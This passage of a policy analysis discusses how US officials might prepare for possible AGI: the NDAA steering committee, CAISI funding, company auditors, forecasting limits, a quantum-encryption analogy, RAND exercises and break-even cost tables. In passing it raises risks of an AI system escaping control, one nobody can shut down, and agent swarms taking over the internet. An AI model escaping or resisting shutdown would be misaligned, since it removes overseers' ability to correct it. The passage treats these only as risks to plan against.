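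The members must analyze where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist now. They must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send their findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish everything except a classified annex. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

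The act doesn't define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, which requires AI to match or exceed people "across any task". If the steering committee uses that definition, it may predict that AGI will arrive much later than if it only requires AI to match people at most mental work.

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has set up the committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public evidence by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry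 Intensifies*, 2026). That period had passed by May 14, when the Pentagon's AI chief, whom the act makes a member, described the department's AI plans to a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) doesn't mention the committee.

Even a committee that met on time would have few resources. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act provides no staff or budget, and that busy members may pass the work to subordinates who mainly want to satisfy the reporting requirement. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. If it first met this fall, it could meet only once or twice.

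Banks' letter is still a useful model for other offices because an analyst can answer its questions without predicting the year AGI will arrive. He asked how precisely the Pentagon can estimate the gap between Chinese and American AI, and what information would make the estimate more precise. He also asked how the United States would detect that China was close to using AI for rapid self-improvement.

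### Intelligence agencies and Congress's own researchers

The intelligence agencies have secret sources and analysts trained to follow Directive 203, but they work mainly abroad. Legal limits on collecting information about Americans make them better placed to assess Chinese laboratories than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that, in their annual threat assessment in March, the agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and concluded that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. That aim is relevant to export controls, but an official can learn little from it about when anyone will build AGI.

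The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also leads the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He therefore oversees the agencies' analysis while helping to carry out the president's AI policy, which makes it harder to meet the directive's requirement that analysis be independent of politics. The task force has commissioned a study of AI's risks from the president's council of science advisers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is a public critic of Anthropic. The study may still be sound, but readers should check whether it includes anyone who disagrees with him.

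Members of Congress can get confidential help from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which works mostly from public sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine federal agencies' records and interview their staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found a Pentagon office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February. GAO is therefore well suited to checking whether CAISI can do its job, but neither GAO nor CRS has routine access to unreleased models. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment with about 140 staff, but stopped funding it in 1995.

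### The auditors the companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the voluntary White House accord. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors will assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. An auditor could approve both without forming a view on when AGI will arrive.

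The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them falls a month before the January 31 deadline for the companies to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to check against. The companies choose whom to hire, and the Associated Press notes that they can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

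The auditors could still become useful to Congress, because they will be working inside all six companies. A committee could ask each company to let its auditor also report publicly how much of the company's AI research happens without people and how far its best internal model exceeds the best one it sells. The committee would also learn something if a company refused.

### Proposals for more capacity, and objections to them

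IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on its equivalent. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, staff working inside the frontier companies, and a network of outside evaluators.

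In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If the bill passed, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

Another proposal is a joint select committee, a temporary committee with members from both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one as a way to act on the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee could bring together work now spread across many committees and hire a few specialists, so that each office wouldn't have to find its own. But it would still need someone to run tests that show who is right when witnesses at a hearing disagree.

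Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because the $84 million is about one ten-thousandth of what Furman estimates the country spends on data centers each year, and CAISI's tests for hacking and weapons risks would be valuable even if AGI were decades away. A stronger objection is that the money might duplicate the auditors' work. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can compare all the companies by the same method and report to the public, while the auditors don't have to do either.

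Capture by industry is a more serious risk. CAISI is officially the industry's main point of contact in government, and it relies on companies' goodwill for access. IFP's plan could make this worse, because staff would work inside the companies and CAISI could pay for some of their safety research. A legal right to test models would help, and so would a waiting period before evaluators could take jobs at companies they had assessed.

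Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps make a weapon could help someone make one. But Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and overshadows risks to privacy and civil rights. Section 1535 offers a reasonable compromise, with a public report and a classified annex. The public report should at least include probabilities, confidence levels and dissents, none of which would help an attacker.

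Politicization is currently the hardest objection to answer. Critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings. Supporters think those ties could bring it more influence and money, and IFP's direct line to a senior official would have similar advantages. The two sides are partly addressing different issues, because CAISI can brief the White House without needing its permission to publish. If Congress increases CAISI's budget, it could also require the agency to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline and to brief committees directly, since more money alone would not ensure that CAISI shares its findings.

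### What to ask for

No existing body can answer the whole question, so a staff member will probably have to divide it up. CAISI can test models, the intelligence agencies can assess China, and GAO can check whether the testers had the access they needed. The National Academies, or another panel without a stake in the companies, could then combine the results. Whoever does the work, the written request should ask for:

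- the exact event and deadline, including the definition of AGI and whether the date refers to capability, deployment or societal effect;
- a probability as a number, with the directive's term beside it;
- a confidence level in a separate sentence, with the reasons for it;
- the assumptions that matter most, and how the probability would change if each were wrong;
- a list of what the analysts saw, what they asked for and did not get, and who could remove material before publication;
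- every author's financial ties to AI companies and to groups campaigning about AI;
- two or three observations within the next year that would raise or lower the probability, and by roughly how much;
- an explanation of any change since the last assessment;
- dissents on the first page, with each dissenter's own probability, reasons and field of expertise.

The request should also specify who writes the summary, since most members may read nothing else. The dissenters should approve the sentences that describe their views, in both the classified and public versions.

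## Deciding while the forecast is still disputed

Even after a careful assessment, an official may be unsure whether AGI is two years away or twenty, and budgets and bills will still come up for a vote. For each possible preparation, the official has to ask how long it would take, what it would cost, and how much harm it might prevent.

### Planning for forecasts to fail

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote *Driving in the Dark* about how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Pentagon forecasts the security threats of the coming decades, then designs tanks and aircraft that will serve for 20 years or more. Danzig expects such forecasts to keep failing, however much analysts improve their methods.

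Danzig's main reason is that a forecast of this kind has to be right about technology, economics, politics and warfare at once, and small events can redirect any of them. In 2000, a badly designed ballot in Palm Beach County, Florida, led about 2,000 Al Gore supporters to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. Gore lost the presidency as a result, and Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq. He thinks timing is even harder to predict than events. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices barely moved in the weeks after the assassination that set it off.

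Danzig's best evidence is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. He also lists events that American planners missed in 1990, such as the breakup of the Soviet Union. The list is weaker evidence because it leaves out whatever the planners got right. Danzig makes the same complaint about people who remember only Winston Churchill's good predictions.

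If he is right, a confident forecast of "no AGI for twenty years" is at least as unreliable as a forecast of "AGI by 2028". He notes that software planners commonly work in 18-month cycles and that experts consider changes over five to ten years generally unpredictable.

Scenarios help people examine their assumptions and watch for signs of which future is arriving. But any small set of scenarios is arbitrary. An agency that planned for AGI in 2030, in 2045 and never could still be unprepared for AI that became expert at hacking years before it could run an office. RAND analysts have used software to generate thousands or even millions of scenarios, which lets planners test a strategy against many futures, although people still have to devise the strategy.

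### Which of Danzig's remedies fit AI

Danzig proposes five remedies: decide faster while postponing some decisions, make production more flexible, buy adaptable equipment, build more for the short term, and encourage competing approaches. He had military equipment in mind, so some of the remedies fit AI policy better than others.

Danzig's advice on timing fits best. In Iraq, all the main types of roadside bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon didn't act on requests for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Danzig wanted a standby purchasing process for such emergencies. Congress could similarly decide in advance who may order urgent tests of an AI model, and within how many days. It could also put off deciding the details that will go out of date soonest, for example by requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities and letting CAISI revise the list of tests every year.

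The principle of adaptability also applies well to AI. Danzig criticized biological detectors that look for a fixed list of germs, because an attacker can alter a germ or create a new one. He suggested routinely testing the blood of police officers and firefighters for signs of infection, which would work whatever the germ. Similarly, a hospital network that can spot an intruder and recover quickly is useful whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent.

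Building for the short term could mean passing AI laws that expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. But companies may wait for a rule to lapse, and an agency with an expiry date may struggle to hire good people. Flexible production is less directly relevant, since the government doesn't build frontier models, but it could help against a disease that someone designed with AI. A Pentagon research program showed that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

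Competition is useful among researchers and government evaluators who use different methods. It would work badly among auditors the companies choose, because the most lenient might get the most business. Competition also depends on being able to recover from failures. The Pentagon can abandon a poor armored vehicle and buy another, but it may not be able to recover if a dangerous AI system escapes.

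### Quantum code-breaking as a model

The US government is already spending money based on a disputed technical forecast. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, could break the public-key encryption that protects most online communication. No such machine is known to exist. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years, but that estimates vary widely.

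Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the machine. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that anyone with long-term secrets must change systems well before it arrives. His rule of thumb, as Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* presents it, is to compare *x* + *y* with *z*:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret;
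- *y* is how many years it will take to change the systems;
- *z* is how many years remain until the machine exists.

If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will be exposed. The excess is how many years' worth of messages an adversary could read while they still needed to be secret. The table applies the rule from the end of 2026, using illustrative secrecy periods and both ends of the 10-to-20-year range.

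| Data | *x* + *y* | Exposed if the machine arrives in 2036 | Exposed if it arrives in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details, systems changed by 2035 | 1 + 9 = 10 | None | None |
| Personnel files, systems changed by 2035 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 9 years' worth | None |
| Personnel files, systems changed by 2030 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 4 years' worth | None |
| Intelligence sources, systems changed by 2030 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 19 years' worth | 9 years' worth |

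The disputed date matters only for the personnel files, because payment details are safe on either date and the intelligence sources are exposed on either. If the machine arrives in 2036, 19 years' worth of intelligence messages will be exposed. Fifteen years' worth have already been sent, and new encryption can't protect any copies that adversaries have made. An office can therefore often tell whether to hurry without deciding which expert is right.

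The rule treats *z* as one number, but experts give probabilities. Mosca put the chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental public-key encryption at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. The year 2026 has nearly passed without a known machine, the outcome he thought more likely. Mosca and Piani (2024) later surveyed other experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* and found an average estimate of roughly 19 to 34 percent within ten years, depending on whether they used the bottom or the top of the experts' chosen ranges. The range rose to 28 to 49 percent in the next survey, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*.

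Some of this apparently sharp one-year rise may come from who replied, since 32 experts answered the earlier survey and 26 the later one. Mosca also runs a company that specializes in protection against quantum computers. Even so, the newer figures suggest a later date than 2031, the year by which he originally put the odds at 50 percent.

### How the deadlines moved

President Biden set the first government-wide goal, and the Trump administration has since brought it forward for the most sensitive systems.

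| When | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Biden, national security memorandum | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| June 22, 2026 | Trump, Executive Order 14412 | Most important civilian systems: new methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031 |
| June 24, 2026 | Office of Management and Budget | Same dates for other systems with highly sensitive data. Everything else by 2035 |
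| October 2026 | NIST | Old methods allowed only at the user's own risk after 2030, and not at all after 2035 |

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) set the 2035 goal, and its *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines. It makes sense to replace the methods for agreeing on keys first, because adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. They can't forge a digital signature, which proves who sent a file, until such a computer exists.

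In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, budget director Vought (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows of a quantum computer that can break current encryption, and wrote only that one may arrive "in the coming decade". He also told agencies to build systems that let them replace an encryption method with little disruption. This is the adaptability Danzig describes, and it would be useful even if an ordinary mathematical discovery broke the encryption instead.

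These deadlines are ambitious. Past encryption changes took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so at the same pace they would reach full use between 2034 and 2044.

Setting a date also doesn't ensure that agencies are prepared. GAO found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations, partly because they lacked encryption experts and reliable ways to identify which systems needed changing. GAO first reported this to the government in September 2025, before Trump's order, so agencies may have made progress since.

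Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, told congressional staff in November that policymakers often wait for an incident before they pay for better security. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

### What carries over to AGI

AGI is a harder case than quantum codebreaking. Anyone can check whether a quantum computer has broken a code, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. Engineers have already written the replacement encryption, but researchers don't yet have a reliable method of controlling very capable AI. New encryption has little effect on how soon a codebreaking quantum computer is built, whereas AI rules could slow AI development or move it to another country.

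Policymakers can still compare a program's lead time with AGI's possible arrival dates when forecasts are disputed. Suppose Congress starts a program in January 2027 that takes two years to be ready, and an official accepts the rough distribution based on Ege Erdil's forecasts, which gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2029 and a 30 percent chance of arriving from 2029 through 2040. The program has a 20 percent chance of being ready only after AGI arrives. If Congress waits two years to start, that chance rises to about 25 percent, assuming the 30 percent is spread evenly over the 12 years.

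On this forecast, delay adds only five percentage points, because even a program that starts now would miss the earliest dates. To reduce the 20 percent, Congress would have to choose measures that take only months, such as emergency plans and agreements on who may see company data. Sarma and colleagues likewise advise officials to start now with whatever they can do quickly. They acknowledge that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready if AGI arrived in the next few years.

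An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, pose a problem similar to that of the recorded messages. Once a company publishes them or a thief copies them, nobody can take them back, and people may later find ways to get more dangerous work out of the same model. Protecting weights is therefore urgent even for someone who expects AGI to take decades.

### What RAND's exercises found about time

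RAND's Day After AGI exercises put participants in a crisis meeting and ask them to advise the president. Girven, who writes about the exercises, says their aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first hear from intelligence agencies that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

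The participants realized they had to judge whether these technical claims were true before they could advise anyone. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

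Bypassing procedures is risky when the company's claim might be wrong. An administration could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand which tests would confirm such a claim, who would run them, and what the president could do while waiting for the results. This would also force people to agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence while they still had time to debate it.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants in an exercise about an AI insurgency wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, along with rapid technical analysis and tougher infrastructure. Another *Infinite Potential* report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), lists better disease surveillance and early warning among the capabilities to build before a biological threat.

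The exercises are good evidence of how officials might get stuck but little evidence of how likely these crises are. RAND wrote an emergency into each one, so participants asked for emergency tools. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The rise of the futurists*, warn that people who plan with fictional scenarios can fixate on one story or be swayed by an exotic or frightening one. A run in which the company's claim turned out to be false, or AI progress stalled, would be a useful comparison.

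### Sorting policies by how much the date matters

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they are worthwhile on any timeline or only on some, and by whether their timing should depend on what AI can do, on measured economic effects, or on neither. The table sorts particular policies both ways. Some placements, including the one for chip controls, are suggestions that go beyond RAND's.

| Policy | Timelines on which it is worthwhile | What its timing should depend on |
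|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test new models | Any | AI capability, with tests before release |
| Emergency plans for AI-driven attacks | Any | AI capability |
| Support for research and technical training | Any | Neither |
| Strict safety requirements for all frontier models | Mainly short | AI capability |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Mainly short | AI capability, including China's |
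| Legal and administrative groundwork for helping displaced workers | Any | Neither, because it takes years |
| Larger payments to displaced workers | Any on which AI displaces many people | Economic effects |
| Waiting to see before doing anything about jobs | Only long | Economic effects |

Analysts at RAND want support for research, training and computing infrastructure to continue whatever officials believe about AGI, because stopping and restarting is expensive. That argument is convincing for researchers, who take years to train, but less so for computing equipment, which goes out of date quickly. How much equipment to buy must therefore depend partly on when people will need it.

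The "no-regrets" steps proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, such as planning for AI systems more capable than today's, are also worthwhile on any timeline. "Low-regret" would be slightly more accurate, since officials who spend a month on AI plans can't spend that month preparing for pandemics or floods.

The Institute for Progress offers a stricter screen. IFP wants any near-term measure to meet five criteria:

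- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

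Government access to a model for 30 days before its release is now voluntary, and Congress could make it compulsory. Such a law would do better than the present arrangement on the fourth criterion, because careless companies could no longer gain a month on careful ones. Congress would have to limit the law to the most capable models to meet the first two criteria. The fifth is the hardest to meet, because an administration could use the power to delay a company it disliked. Congress could reduce that danger by letting the company release the model if the testers missed their deadline.

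Some of IFP's own proposals meet the criteria more easily than others. It recommends stronger chip controls, which are hard to justify under the third criterion if AGI is far off, though military reasons for the controls could still satisfy it.

### Does the greater danger lie in doing too little?

People who want early action often argue that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, the harm could be enormous, whereas if it arrives in 2050, the government will only have hired experts and built tests sooner than it needed to.

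In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should prepare for an AI crisis this decade, whether or not they are optimistic about the technology. They point to September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned a president's plans. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst form those forces might take. Chorev and Predd also recommend humility, since nobody knows how AI will develop. Their argument supports having a plan ready much more strongly than it supports acting as if the worst had already begun.

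Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case. Money and attention devoted to a speculative danger can't go to present ones. Rules that come too early may favor large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source developers, or keep hospitals and banks from using AI to defend themselves. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and nobody can count products that were never built. The argument that preparing too little is far worse than preparing too much can also justify almost any expense, since someone can always point to a catastrophe that the spending might prevent.

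Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform society over decades. They favor building resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as better cybersecurity, more reporting of accidents and wider use of AI by defenders. They fear that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

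Resilience also appeals to some people who take near-term AGI much more seriously. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for enemies' AI weapons, whatever course AGI takes. The strategy isn't meant to win or slow the race to AGI.

The two camps can therefore agree on many defenses, but they still disagree about restrictions. That disagreement is mainly about whether society could recover from the first serious failure. If it could, officials can learn from accidents and tighten the rules afterwards, as they did with cars and aircraft. If the first failure might be an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, waiting for it before tightening the rules would be too dangerous. Resilience also takes time to build, so anyone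 who relies on it has a reason to start early.

RAND's guide accepts that it is better to act too early than too late on security testing, where being early wastes relatively little money. It is more cautious about applying this argument to other precautions, which seems right because the argument depends on how much a precaution costs.

### A break-even calculation

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance that it will be needed multiplied by the loss it would then prevent. Nobody knows that loss in advance, but an office can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the precaution.

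Three years of CAISI at the $84 million a year that IFP recommends would cost $252 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the country will need the larger agency in that time, the spending is worthwhile only if the agency would then prevent a loss of more than $2.52 billion. At a 1 percent chance, the loss prevented would have to exceed $25.2 billion.

The avoided loss is only the part of the damage that CAISI would prevent. If it would prevent a tenth of the damage from a disaster, the disaster itself must be ten times as costly:

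| Chance that CAISI is needed | Break-even damage if it would prevent all of it | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $2.52 billion | $25.2 billion |
| 1 percent | $25.2 billion | $252 billion |
| 0.1 percent | $252 billion | $2.52 trillion |

Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $300 billion and the chance of it happening were 10 percent, CAISI would have to prevent just under 1 percent of the damage to pay for itself. If the chance were 1 percent, it would have to prevent 8.4 percent of the damage.

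Most of these inputs are guesses. The $84 million is a proposed budget, and three years is an arbitrary period. No one has measured the chance of such a disaster or how much of it a testing agency could prevent, and the damage estimate comes from the head of a company with a stake in the debate. The calculation also leaves out CAISI's other benefits, such as finding ordinary security flaws, and counts the $10 million a year that CAISI already receives as a new cost. Subtracting that money lowers the break-even loss at a 10 percent chance to $2.22 billion, a small change given that the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten.

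The method is more useful for telling cheap precautions from expensive ones. Suppose a licensing system cost the economy $50 billion a year, or $150 billion over three years. If there were a 10 percent chance that the system would be needed, it would have to avoid a loss of $1.5 trillion to break even. At 1 percent, it would have to avoid a loss of $15 trillion, roughly half of what the US economy produces in a year.

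Officials should ask how much each extra dollar spent on a policy reduces the risk. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will argue that the loss would be far greater than any of these figures, so even the licensing system is worth its cost. But the same argument would justify almost any policy, including one with a one-in-a-million chance of helping.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent, CAISI would prevent 2 percent of the damage, and the licensing system would prevent 10 percent. CAISI pays for itself if the disaster would cost more than $126 billion. The licensing system costs about $149.7 billion more than CAISI and would prevent another 8 percent of the damage, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about $18.7 trillion. A member of Congress who fears extinction and one who fears a very bad cyberattack would disagree about licensing,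 but on these numbers both should vote to fund CAISI.
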